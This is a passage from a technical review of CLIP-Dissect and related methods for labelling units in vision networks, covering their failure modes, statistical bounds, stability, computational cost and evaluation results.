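CLIP-Dissect can label a unit correctly even when no probing image shows the unit's concept, because it doesn't check whether a word is true of any image. In any set of images, some activate the great white heron unit more than others, even if none shows a heron. The unit probably responds to features such as a long neck, a pale body and water, which some pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs share. CLIP learned from other images but probably uses similar features, so the same pictures slightly raise its score for "great white heron". The two models therefore rank the same images as most like a heron.

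SoftWPMI can turn this small rise into a label because it compares each word's fit with the word's average fit across the layer. Suppose 20 of the layer's 1,000 output units, for whales, seals, sharks and so on, all have dolphins among their top images, and "grey whale" fits the images of all 20 equally well. Its score for any of them can't exceed log(1,000/20), or 3.9. "Great white heron" fits the dolphins less well, but suppose it fits the top images of only two units better than it fits the rest of the layer. Its score can reach log(1,000/2), or 6.2. It can therefore become a unit's label even if CLIP gives "grey whale" a higher score on every one of the unit's top images.

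The candidate list also affected the labels. Exact names such as "great white heron" come from the list of class names, which includes "grey whale" but not "dolphin". A list of common words would have included "dolphin" as well.

The same mechanism can give a high score to a wrong label. Suppose a hidden unit responds to any pale curved shape against water. Its top CIFAR-100 images could be the same dolphins, and it could get the label "great white heron" with the same score. Such errors were common among the output units, where CLIP-Dissect gave wrong names to 72 of the 118 dog units and 37 of the 59 bird units. The score is little help in spotting these errors, because it is less reliable with CIFAR-100 images than with ImageNet images. Network Dissection is safer in this case because it can leave a unit unlabelled.

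Looking at the top images doesn't solve the problem either. A person who sees dolphins and dinosaurs there would probably reject the correct label, "great white heron", and might accept "dolphin", which is wrong. A better check is to add photographs of herons to the probing images and see whether they activate the unit more than the dolphins do. The photographs need no annotation.

### When the images always show two things together

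Probing images can also mislead when they contain the right concept but never show it alone. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "underwater", although Oikarinen and Weng think it probably responds to blue. People who described the unit from its top images made the same mistake, so the error probably comes from the images, and a better similarity function might not have fixed it. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, at least four units got the label "snorkeling", while MILAN's descriptions of them mostly mention blue or green objects.

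A probing set with more pictures of blue things out of the water, such as painted walls and fabric, would separate the two explanations. Contrastive images can help only if the set contains such pictures.

### How far down the ranking does a label hold?

A label that fits a unit's strongest responses may not fit its weaker ones. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng looked at some of the most interpretable units in two networks, randomly sampling from the 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images that activated each unit most. The labels matched the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed concepts only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple features held up better than labels for objects.

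Part of this drift occurs because some concepts appear in few images. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, so even a perfect detector for one class would have matching photographs only in its top 0.1%, and the rest of its top 1% would show something else. Oikarinen and Weng give the same explanation for why labels for objects drift more than labels for colours, which appear in far more images.

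A label isn't wrong just because the probing set runs out of matching images, but a unit that responds strongly to several concepts would show the same drift. Telling the two cases apart requires the activations as well as the images. If the activation falls sharply after the first 50 images, the label describes most of what the unit responds to, but if it stays high while the images change, the label is incomplete. The check's reported results don't include these activations, and they cover only a few units, chosen for being easy to interpret.

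### How many images are enough?

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "merchandising" once, "slogan" once and "signage" twice, and another "sculpture" once, "reptiles" once and "python" twice. Yan and colleagues conclude that labels become more accurate with more images, though they show only a few examples.

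Labels from 100 probing images should be poor, because every image is then among every unit's top 100 and only the order of the images distinguishes one unit from another.

Yan and colleagues also derive how far a score measured on the probing images can be from its true value. They treat the images as a random sample from some larger population, and the true value is the score over that whole population. The simplest case is a score equal to the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, meaning that both are present or both are absent. With N images and M candidate words, the measured scores of all the words are within r of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, where

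r = √( log(2M/δ) / (2N) )

With 50,000 images, 20,000 words and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.012. Cutting the list to 1,000 words lowers r only to 0.010, but cutting the images to 500 raises it to 0.12. The number of words matters little because it appears inside a logarithm.

The result is much worse for rare concepts if the score is recall, the share of the concept's own images that activate the unit, because N then counts only the images that show the concept. For a class with 50 photographs, r is about 0.37, so there is almost no guarantee that the measured score is close to the true one. A large probing set can therefore be too small for a particular concept.

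These formulas don't cover SoftWPMI. For WPMI and several other scores, Yan and colleagues estimated the error by repeated sampling and found that it mostly shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as well. The guarantee also applies only to the population the images came from. A million more CIFAR-100 pictures would make the estimate more precise for CIFAR-100 pictures, but wouldn't show how the unit responds to photographs of birds.

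### What happens when the images change?

The best-known test of how changing the probing images affects unit labels used Network Dissection rather than CLIP. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled the units of a ResNet-18 scene classifier once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), two of the datasets that make up Broden. For 123 units, both datasets gave a label above Network Dissection's cutoff. About half of these units got very different labels from the two datasets (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix's fuller list). One unit was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

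Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the changed units respond to two concepts, one visible in each set, and found that only 7 of the 69 passed the cutoff for both. They think the changes come from differences in what the sets contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend probing images that resemble the network's training data, which fits the ImageNet result above.

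Their test changes the words along with the images, because each set has its own annotations. For instance, ADE20k has "plant" where Pascal has "potted plant". Repeating the test with a CLIP-based method, using the same words for both sets, would show how much the images matter on their own. Oikarinen and Weng's comparison of four image sets comes closest to this, but it covers only output units.

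Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the probing images and counted how many units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 got a different label. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of the 255 brightness steps, is hard to see. It changed 28.7% of MILAN's descriptions, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 28%, but only 6.1% of Network Dissection's labels. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures were 41.8% and 17.6%. The paper counted any new word as a change for Network Dissection, but counted a MILAN description as changed if its similarity to the old one fell below a threshold.

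They then deliberately changed the images, using an algorithm that adjusts the pixels so that a unit responds less to its current concept and more to another. Altering fewer than 10% of the images, by at most 4/255 per pixel, changed Network Dissection's label for 96% of the tested units in that VGG-16 layer. Steering a unit to a particular wrong label was harder and worked for 57% of them at 6/255. In one case, changing 2,532 of Broden's roughly 63,300 images changed the label from "bus" to "bed". Someone supplying the probing images could in principle use this method to hide what a network had learned. Checking the network's accuracy on those images might not reveal the changes, because accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in a similar attack on MILAN.

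Srivastava and colleagues describe their approach as applicable to all methods of this kind, but they didn't test any CLIP-based labels. CLIP-Dissect may be easy to attack this way because its label for a unit depends mainly on 100 images. An attacker would have to change which images those are, but not CLIP's scores for them.

### Resampling the images

Yan and colleagues did test CLIP-Dissect, with a milder change to the probing set. They drew a new set of the same size from the original images, with replacement, so that some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They repeated this 100 times, labelled each unit every time, and recorded how often its most frequent label came up. On average, each new set leaves out about 37% of the original images. The image that activates a unit most, which has the largest weight in SoftWPMI, is therefore missing from more than a third of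 the runs.

The table gives the averages for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. The last two columns show how many different labels it takes to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Labels for 90%, CLIP-Dissect | Labels for 90%, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
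| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

For the vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent label came up in only about half of the runs. Some of the other labels may be near-synonyms, which the test counts as changes, so substantially different labels were probably less common than this suggests. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of a unit's response. That fits the first two networks, but on ConvNeXt, Network Dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect.

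Resampling is a mild test, because every new set comes from the same source as the original. Replacing ImageNet photographs with a different kind of image would probably change more labels. A stable label can also be wrong. If a unit responds to blue and every blue photograph in the set shows the sea, the method will label the unit "underwater" in nearly every run.

Even so, a user can run this test on any unit without knowing the right label. Yan and colleagues use it to return a set of labels instead of one, adding labels from the most frequent down until they cover 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label, provided that label is on the candidate list and its true score exceeds every other word's by some margin. Because the activations and CLIP embeddings can be reused, the 100 runs added only about 30% to the running time on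 ConvNeXt with Broden's 1,198 concepts, though they more than doubled it with 20,000 words.

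## How fast is the method, and what is lost without segmentation masks?

The resampling test requires relabelling a network 100 times, which is practical only because CLIP-Dissect is fast. Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods at labelling every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 on one Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card from 2016. The times per unit in the table are each method's total time divided by the 3,904 units in those layers.

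| Method | Total time | Time per unit | Compared with CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | 0.06 s | 1 |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | 0.85 s | 14 times as long |
| Network Dissection | over 4 hours | over 3.7 s | over 60 times |
| Compositional Explanations | far over 14 hours | far over 13 s | over 200 times |

Compositional Explanations is a 2020 extension of Network Dissection that labels a unit with a logical combination of concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog". It is slow because it searches many combinations for each unit.

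The table leaves out the human work behind the slower methods, such as annotating pixels for Broden and writing the descriptions that MILAN learned from. Counting that work would make CLIP-Dissect's advantage much larger. Because the published times are totals, counting the operations in each step is the best way to see where the savings come from.

### Where the cost goes

With 60,000 probing images and 20,000 concept words, the concept-activation matrix P has 1.2 billion entries and takes about 4.8 GB in 32-bit numbers. The CLIP embeddings used to compute it take about 0.16 GB at 512 numbers each, as in CLIP's ViT-B/16 model, so a user who is short of memory can store those and compute P in pieces.

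P can be reused, so labelling a second network with the same images and words takes only one pass of the images through that network, and this pass can record every layer at once. Adding a word takes one pass through CLIP's text encoder and adds one column to P.

Scoring also takes little compute. SoftWPMI uses 100 images per unit, so for each unit it reads only 100 × 20,000 = 2 million of P's 1.2 billion entries. The correction for the rest of the layer adds almost no computation, because it averages totals that the method has already computed for the other units.

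Averaging each activation map saves even more. For one image of the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the maps of the five ResNet-50 layers contain about 2.3 million numbers, and averaging reduces them to 3,904. Over 60,000 images, this reduces the data from roughly 550 GB to 1 GB. Network Dissection has to process the maps themselves. Averaging makes CLIP-Dissect so fast, but it also discards the location of the activations.

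### Labelling a whole layer

When each label takes a fraction of a second, researchers can look for patterns across thousands of units. Oikarinen and Weng did this with the final layer of the ResNet-50, which connects 2,048 hidden units to 1,000 class outputs through about 2 million weights. A large positive weight means that the hidden unit strongly raises the class's score. They labelled the hidden units with CLIP-Dissect, used the class names as labels for the outputs, and used mpnet to measure how similar the two labels were for every connection.

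Strongly connected units tended to have similar labels. The correlation between weight and label similarity was r = 0.120 over all 2 million weights and r = 0.258 over the 50,000 largest. When Oikarinen and Weng averaged the similarity over the top k weights, it fell exponentially as k grew. In their example, the three hidden units with the largest weights to one class seemed to detect that class already. They conclude that the second-to-last layer represents some classes almost completely in single units.

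The correlation is real but modest. At 0.120, the weight accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in similarity, and at 0.258 for about 7%. Oikarinen and Weng also report p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with 2 million pairs even a correlation of 0.01 would be highly significant. The increase among the largest weights is more informative, because restricting a sample to one end of its range usually weakens a correlation. This suggests that the pattern is concentrated in the strongest connections.

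The correlation can be low even when most of the labels are right, because a unit that responds to snow should have a large weight to a class such as "ski", although the two words aren't close in meaning. The correlation also gives some independent support for the labels, because CLIP-Dissect never uses the weights. If its labels were unrelated to what the units contribute to the output, the correlation would be close to zero.

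### Naming sparse-autoencoder features

Speed matters more for sparse autoencoders, which can turn one layer into many thousands of features. At the rates in the table, 16,384 features would take CLIP-Dissect about 16 minutes and Network Dissection more than 16 hours. The CLIP-Dissect estimate is probably too high, since part of its running time doesn't grow with the number of units.

SoftWPMI suits sparse-autoencoder features less well than ordinary units, because these features are exactly zero on most images. If a feature is active on only 30 images in the probing set, SoftWPMI still uses 100. It fills ranks 31 to 100 with images on which the feature is zero, in an arbitrary order, and gives each a membership of at least 0.97. With a long word list, where the score is close to a weighted vote, these 70 images have about 38% of the total weight. Setting the membership of inactive images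 to zero would fix this.

A second approach needs no probing images. If the autoencoder was trained on CLIP's image embeddings, each feature's direction lies in CLIP's shared image-text space. The label can then be the word whose text embedding is closest to that direction, as in *CFM*. Comparing 16,384 features with the 98,619 words that *Sparse CLIP* uses takes about 1.6 billion cosine similarities, slightly more than computing the matrix P in the example above.

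This approach is limited to models that share CLIP's embedding space, so it can't label the units of a ResNet-50 trained on class labels. It also doesn't use the images that activate a feature, so it can label a feature "heron" because its direction is closest to that text, even if the feature is mostly active on photographs of lakes.

### What averaging discards

Oikarinen and Weng say the main limitation of CLIP-Dissect compared with earlier methods is the loss of spatial information, which makes low-level concepts harder to detect. In their worst example, CLIP-Dissect completely missed that a unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 responds to white backgrounds, because CLIP mostly scores a picture by its main subject. The unit's activation map would have shown that the unit was active everywhere except on the subject.

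Units that respond to a small part of an object have a similar problem. Suppose a unit responds to beaks. Its top images show whole birds, and CLIP may score "bird" at 0.28 and "beak" at 0.24 on each of them. The correction for the rest of the layer might still favour "beak" if many other units respond to birds, but nothing in the unit's own data shows that it responds to the beak.

In the second of the five layers of the same ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect still correctly labelled a unit that responds to printed text, while MILAN, which uses information about where a unit is active, did not. Human ratings also don't show that early layers have worse labels. Two evaluators judged whether each label matched a unit's ten top images, and the first layer had the highest average rating in both networks tested, at 0.805 for a ResNet-18 and 0.815 for a ResNet-50. But the evaluators judged labels against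 whole images, so a label like "underwater" for a unit that responds to blue could still get a high rating.

Keeping the activation maps wouldn't be enough to recover location information, because CLIP would also have to score parts of the image. FALCON, SemanticLens and *Describe-and-Dissect* use crops for this. In a test of *Describe-and-Dissect* on one unit in the third group of layers of a ResNet-50, the crops removed candidate descriptions that came only from things elsewhere in the image, though one unit is little evidence.

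### Masking the image before CLIP scores it

*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) uses masks instead of crops. It uses a unit's activation map to hide the parts of each image where the unit is inactive, then uses CLIP to match what remains with a list of concepts. A mask can follow an irregular region, whereas a rectangular crop often includes other objects. For the beak unit, the mask would hide most of the bird, so "beak" would probably score higher than "bird".

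To compare labels, they generated images from each label and measured what share of them activated the unit as strongly as its top 0.1% of images. The table gives the averages for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Group of layers | CLIP-Dissect | SAND |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.154 | 0.239 |
| Layer 2 | 0.143 | 0.158 |
| Layer 3 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| Layer 4 | 0.228 | 0.381 |
| All | 0.157 | 0.232 |

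SAND is ahead in every group, but the standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.045, so only the difference in layer 4 is clearly larger than chance would explain. It is surprising that layer 4 gains the most, because location should matter most in early layers, where units respond to small details. Layer 4's masks are also coarse, because its maps are only 7 × 7 for an image of the usual size, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels.

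Part of the gain may come from SAND's vocabulary and prompt templates rather than from masking. SAND chooses from more than 190,000 words and short phrases taken from product descriptions and image captions, and it puts each one into 20 templates such as "a photo of a {}." CLIP-Dissect normally uses 20,000 single words and no template. Testing both methods with the same list and templates would show how much the masks contribute.

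The labels depend only moderately on how the masks are made. When Srinivas and colleagues changed the mask threshold from its usual value of 0.10 to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.20, 86–88% of the labels in layer 4 and 76–78% of those in layer 1 stayed exactly the same. Many of the labels that changed had a similar meaning to the originals. They tested 50 units in each group.

Like crops, masks don't help when the misleading feature occupies the same pixels as the unit's concept. If a unit responds to blue and its top images were taken underwater, the active region is water, so the masked image still shows water. Masking can also make recognition harder, since CLIP learned from complete pictures and a patch of fur on a blank background may be hard to identify.

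Masking also makes a method much slower than CLIP-Dissect. Each unit needs its own mask for an image, so CLIP can't embed the images once and reuse the results for every unit. If a method masked 100 images for each of the 3,904 units in the timing test, CLIP would have to embed 390,400 masked images, almost eight times the ImageNet validation set. For a second network, CLIP would have to embed a new set of masked images.

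### Circling each position

*Supplementary Materials for Show and Tell* (2025) describes a way to add location information using an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the number of units. The method lays a grid over each image and draws a red circle around one grid position at a time. CLIP embeds each circled copy and scores it against every concept. This gives a version of P with a score for each image, concept and position, which can be compared directly with activation maps. The method was designed for concept bottleneck models, but the same table could be used to label units.

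The circles don't depend on any unit, so the table can be reused for every model and layer, like the ordinary P, but it is much larger. A 7 × 7 grid needs 49 passes through the image encoder for each image, or 2.45 million for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. With 20,000 words, the table would have 49 billion entries and take up about 196 GB. With 1,000 words it would take up 9.8 GB, so this approach is practical only with a much shorter list than CLIP-Dissect uses.

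### Segmentation with any list of words

Another option is to return to segmentation masks but let a model draw them for any word. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replace the human masks in Compositional Explanations with the output of an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which assigns each pixel of an image a word from a given list. They mainly use CAT-Seg, which is built on a CLIP-type model, so this approach still relies on CLIP's match between images and text.

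The method first uses a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, it searches for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", whose masks have the highest IoU with the positions where the activation falls in that range. With 150 concepts, there are about 30 million ordered ways to join three of them with those operators. Trying them all would take too long, so the search keeps only the five best combinations at each step and extends those.

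They compared masks from three sources: human annotations, a "closed" segmentation model that can name only the concepts it was trained on, and their own open-vocabulary model. They tested a scene classifier with ADE20k images, which have human annotations, and a bird-species classifier. For the bird classifier, the open and closed models segmented bird photographs from the CUB dataset, but the human-mask method had to use ADE20k images because the bird photographs had no suitable human masks. The table covers the strongest activation range. Its last three columns give average ratings, from 1 to 5, for how many of a label's concepts appeared in the active regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and were useful for the classifier's task (relevance).

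| Network | Masks | IoU | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 0.070 | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Closed model | 0.065 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open model | 0.079 | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human, on ADE20k | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Closed model | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open model | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

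On scenes, the open model's masks did about as well as human ones, and the small lead in IoU is far below the standard deviation between units (0.044). On birds, the open model did much better on relevance. With ADE20k images, the human-mask method gave labels such as "pool table" and "car" to units of the bird classifier. The closed model's labels mostly contained "bird", which applies to every image in the set and also explains the model's high alignment score.

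The IoU figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each method is scored against its own masks. If the segmentation model mistakes storage tanks for arcade machines, a unit that responds to tanks gets a high IoU for the wrong label "arcade machine". The ratings don't have this problem, but only 60 units per network were divided among three methods and three questions. Each rating in the table therefore covers about seven units, and different methods were rated on different units.

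The labels also depend on which masks the method uses. On the scene classifier, the open-model labels and the human-mask labels shared 91% of their concepts in the second-weakest activation range but only 56% in the strongest. Some differences are minor, such as "CD player" versus "video player". But 19% of the concepts in the strongest range differed and rarely or never appeared in the same images, so they weren't just different names for the same thing.

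### What the masks cost

La Rosa and Gilpin ran their experiments on an RTX 3090, a newer card than the P100. CAT-Seg took 15 to 20 minutes to segment most of the image sets. For the bird photographs, it took about 25 minutes for each of eight groups of concepts. They report a total of about five hours, although eight runs of 25 minutes would take a little over three.

The groups are needed because the model must choose exactly one word for every pixel. If "animal" and "cat" are in the same group, the model can give a cat's pixels only one of the two words, even though both are correct. If a group contains no suitable word for something in the image, the model assigns a wrong one. A user can reduce such errors by adding words like "background" and "other", but how well this works depends on how the segmentation model was trained.

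The search for combinations takes most of the time. It took up to two minutes per unit for most networks and four to five minutes for the bird classifier. At that rate, the 2,048 units in the classifier's last convolutional layer take about six to seven days. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.06 seconds per unit in the timing test, on a slower card. That is several thousand times faster, though the outputs differ, since the slower method gives a formula for each of five activation ranges.

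Memory also limits the word list. Before the segmentation model picks a word for each pixel, it must store a score for every word at every pixel. With 10,000 words, one 512 × 512 image requires 2.6 billion numbers, or about 10.5 GB. CLIP-Dissect needs 10,000 numbers for the same image. La Rosa and Gilpin say they would like to test every word in a vocabulary of that size but that memory limits prevent it, so this method recovers location but uses a much shorter list.

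They didn't compare their labels with CLIP-Dissect's, saying that the two kinds of method have different goals, so there is no direct evidence that the extra days of computing give better labels for the same units. A user could combine the methods by labelling the whole network with CLIP-Dissect, finding the few units that matter most for a question, and running the slower method on only those. For the four units that mattered most for "ski resort" in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, making the masks and searching for formulas would take about half an hour.

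## How accurate are the labels?

Hidden units come without correct labels to check against, so researchers test labelling methods indirectly. They label output units, whose correct labels are the class names, or ask people whether a label fits a unit's top images. They also generate images from a label to see whether the unit responds, and use labels to predict a unit's activations on real photographs. CLIP-Dissect labels output units very well. Its labels for hidden units are clearly better than random words, but how it ranks against other methods depends on the test.

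### Output units

Oikarinen and Weng used three methods to label the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then compared each label with the unit's class name. On mpnet similarity, where an exact match scores 1, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.526, Network Dissection 0.295 and MILAN 0.279. CLIP-Dissect still scored highest, at 0.366, when it used CIFAR-100 as its probing images.

Much of Network Dissection's deficit probably comes from its word list. Broden lacks ImageNet's class names, and even CLIP-Dissect reached only 0.420 with Broden's words. A fairer comparison used a ResNet-18 trained on the scenes of Places365. Both methods used Broden's images and words, and the test covered only the 267 output units whose class names are in Broden's word list. CLIP-Dissect labelled 155 of them correctly (58.05%) and Network Dissection 117 (43.82%), although only Network Dissection had the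 human annotations. This is good evidence that CLIP's scores can replace annotations, at least for scenes.

The accuracies overstate the gap between the two methods. The mean mpnet similarity between label and class name was 0.702 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.670 for Network Dissection. If those averages cover the same 267 units, the mean for wrong labels alone was 0.29 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.41 for Network Dissection, so Network Dissection's wrong labels were closer in meaning to the correct ones. The test also removes the location information that Network Dissection was designed to use, because an output unit returns a single number per image.

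Output units are easy to label with any method based on CLIP because their classes already have names and the photographs usually show the class as the main subject, which is what CLIP recognizes best. A hidden unit may respond to a texture, part of an object, two unrelated things, or something people have no name for. The 95% accuracy that CLIP-Dissect reached with ImageNet's class names is therefore probably an upper limit for hidden layers.

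### Naming the class from one hidden unit

Oikarinen and Weng also tested hidden units automatically, using the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50. For each image, they found the unit that contributed most to the network's predicted class, measured by activation times weight. They then predicted the class whose name was most similar to that unit's label.

CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right class for 10.28% of the images, compared with 3.36% for Network Dissection's and 2.31% for MILAN's. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The figures are low partly because a correct label can point to the wrong class, such as "snow" for a unit that matters for ski photographs.

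Labels score higher on this test when they resemble class names. A list of 20,000 common words contains many of the simpler class names, such as "spider". MILAN tends to write generic descriptions, and Broden has few names of animals or products. CLIP-Dissect's threefold lead over Network Dissection therefore reflects its vocabulary as well as its scoring.

### Ratings by people

The most direct evidence on hidden units comes from two rating studies of CLIP-Dissect. In the smaller one, two evaluators rated 500 randomly chosen units, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. They saw a unit's ten most highly activating images and its label, and answered whether the label matched:

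- "yes" (1 point) if it described most of the images well
- "maybe" (0.5) if it described about half of them well, or most of them too generically or slightly inaccurately
- "no" (0) if it described most of them poorly

The average was 0.655. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, and one said yes while the other said no for only 2.4%.

Oikarinen and Weng later repeated the study with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers rated each unit's label on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, for up to 200 units per layer. The average rating was 3.57. The table gives both sets of ratings.

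| Layer | Two evaluators, ResNet-18 | Two evaluators, ResNet-50 | Crowd, ResNet-18 | Crowd, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Layer group 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Layer group 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Layer group 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Layer group 4 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

In both studies, labels are least accurate in the middle layers. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that features there are harder to describe, whereas early units respond to simple features such as colours and late units to whole objects or scenes, all of which have names. The lowest average score was 0.410, for the third layer group of the ResNet-18, which is below a "maybe".

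As a control in the crowd study, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the labels of ten units per layer with random words from the list, and raters still gave these an average of 2.61. A random word should score close to 1, so some raters were careless or generous. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57, a little past the midpoint between "neutral" and "agree". This is much better than chance, but only about 40% of the way from 2.61 to a perfect 5.

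Neither study included labels from another method, so they can't show whether people would rate CLIP-Dissect's labels above those from MILAN or Network Dissection. Both studies also tested each label against the ten images that activate the unit most, which are among the images CLIP-Dissect used to choose the label.

### Does the score warn of a bad label?

CLIP-Dissect bases its cutoff for interpretable units, a SoftWPMI score of 0.16, on the ratings of the 500 units. The average rating was 0.75 above the cutoff, 0.53 below it and 0.655 overall, which implies that about 58% of the rated units were above the cutoff. Across all the units in the five layers, the share was higher, at 69.7% in one network and 77.8% in the other. This is likely because the rated sample had the same number of units from every layer, while about half of each network's units are in the last group, where scores are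 probably higher.

The score is informative, but it is a weak filter. Labels below the cutoff averaged slightly better than a "maybe" and accounted for about a third of all the rating points. Discarding them would remove many adequate labels, and the rest would still average only 0.75.

Oikarinen and Weng chose the 0.16 cutoff to reach the 0.75 average, so that average can't also count as a test of the cutoff. A fair test would apply the cutoff to units they hadn't used to choose it. They could have run this test on the crowd ratings, which cover many more units, but they don't report doing so.

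The CLIP-Dissect paper concludes that 20–30% of units have no simple explanation. But a unit may also score low because the right word is missing from the list or because CLIP misses the concept, as it did with the unit for white backgrounds. The figure is better read as the share of units for which CLIP-Dissect found no clearly fitting word.

### Testing a label with generated images

Human raters see only images that a unit already responds to. Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy to test a label on new images. A unit that responds to submarines, for example, should also respond to generated images of submarines. CoSy uses Stable Diffusion XL to generate 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label, or "photo of" followed by the label for networks trained on scenes. It then compares the unit's activations on these images with its activations on a control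 set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation set of the network's training data.

CoSy reports two scores. The first is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one control image and one generated image in which the generated image activates the unit more:

AUC = (1 / (n · m)) Σ_a Σ_b 1[a < b]

Here a runs over the n control activations, b runs over the m activations on generated images, and 1[a < b] is 1 if a is smaller than b and 0 otherwise. A useless label gives about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The other score is the mean activation difference (MAD), which measures how far the generated images raise the unit's mean activation, in standard deviations of the control activations:

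MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

Suppose the control activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two generated images give activations of 3.5 and 5. The first exceeds three of the four controls and the second exceeds all four, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The controls have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.29, and the generated images have a mean of 4.25, so the MAD is (4.25 − 2.5)/1.29, or about 1.36.

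Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet networks. The true class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a randomly chosen class name had 0.44 to 0.49. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to real photographs of the same class. So the test works when the label names an object the generator can draw.

The test is also slow. Generating 50 images for each of three labels took about 12 minutes on three data-centre graphics cards. At that rate, testing one label for each of the 3,904 units in the five ResNet-50 layers would take about 11 days, while CLIP-Dissect labels them in four minutes. Published results therefore cover only 50 to 200 units per network.

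### The first ranking

Kopf and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect with MILAN and INVERT, a 2023 method that needs images labelled with concepts but no pixel masks. INVERT chooses the concept whose images the unit separates best from all other images, measured by AUC. The table gives the average AUC for 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each network.

| Network | Training data | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
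|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

INVERT had the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but it did so much worse than CLIP-Dissect on DINO that their averages are almost equal (0.88 for INVERT and 0.89 for CLIP-Dissect). CLIP-Dissect had the higher average MAD, 3.5 to INVERT's 3.0. INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by AUC, although it does so using real images.

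MILAN's labels did little better than random ones. Kopf and colleagues point out that MILAN often produces abstract phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Some of MILAN's labels are too vague to be useful, while others may be correct but score poorly because they are hard to illustrate. For example, "white areas" would be a good label for the unit that responds to white backgrounds, but it might still fail this test.

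Kopf and colleagues include FALCON only in a separate comparison of the layers of a ResNet-18, because it labels few units. With its usual thresholds for activation and CLIP similarity, it could label only 7 units in layer group 2, 5 in group 3 and 15 in group 4, about 3% of the units in those groups. They set both thresholds to zero so they could draw 50 random units per layer, and with that setting FALCON's AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

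This result is unfair to FALCON, because with the thresholds at zero it has to label units that it was designed to skip. But Kopf and colleagues also tested all the methods on the 27 units that FALCON accepts, and FALCON still had a lower MAD than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. In FALCON's own user study, people strongly preferred its labels to MILAN's, but the task was built around FALCON's selection rule.

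### Why early layers score lower

Every method scored lower on the early layers of the ResNet-18 than on the late ones. But people rated CLIP-Dissect's labels highest in the first layer, and higher in layer group 1 than in group 3. Kopf and colleagues attribute the low scores to methods naming objects when the unit responds to something simpler, such as a texture. That is probably part of the reason, but the highest possible AUC is also lower for common concepts.

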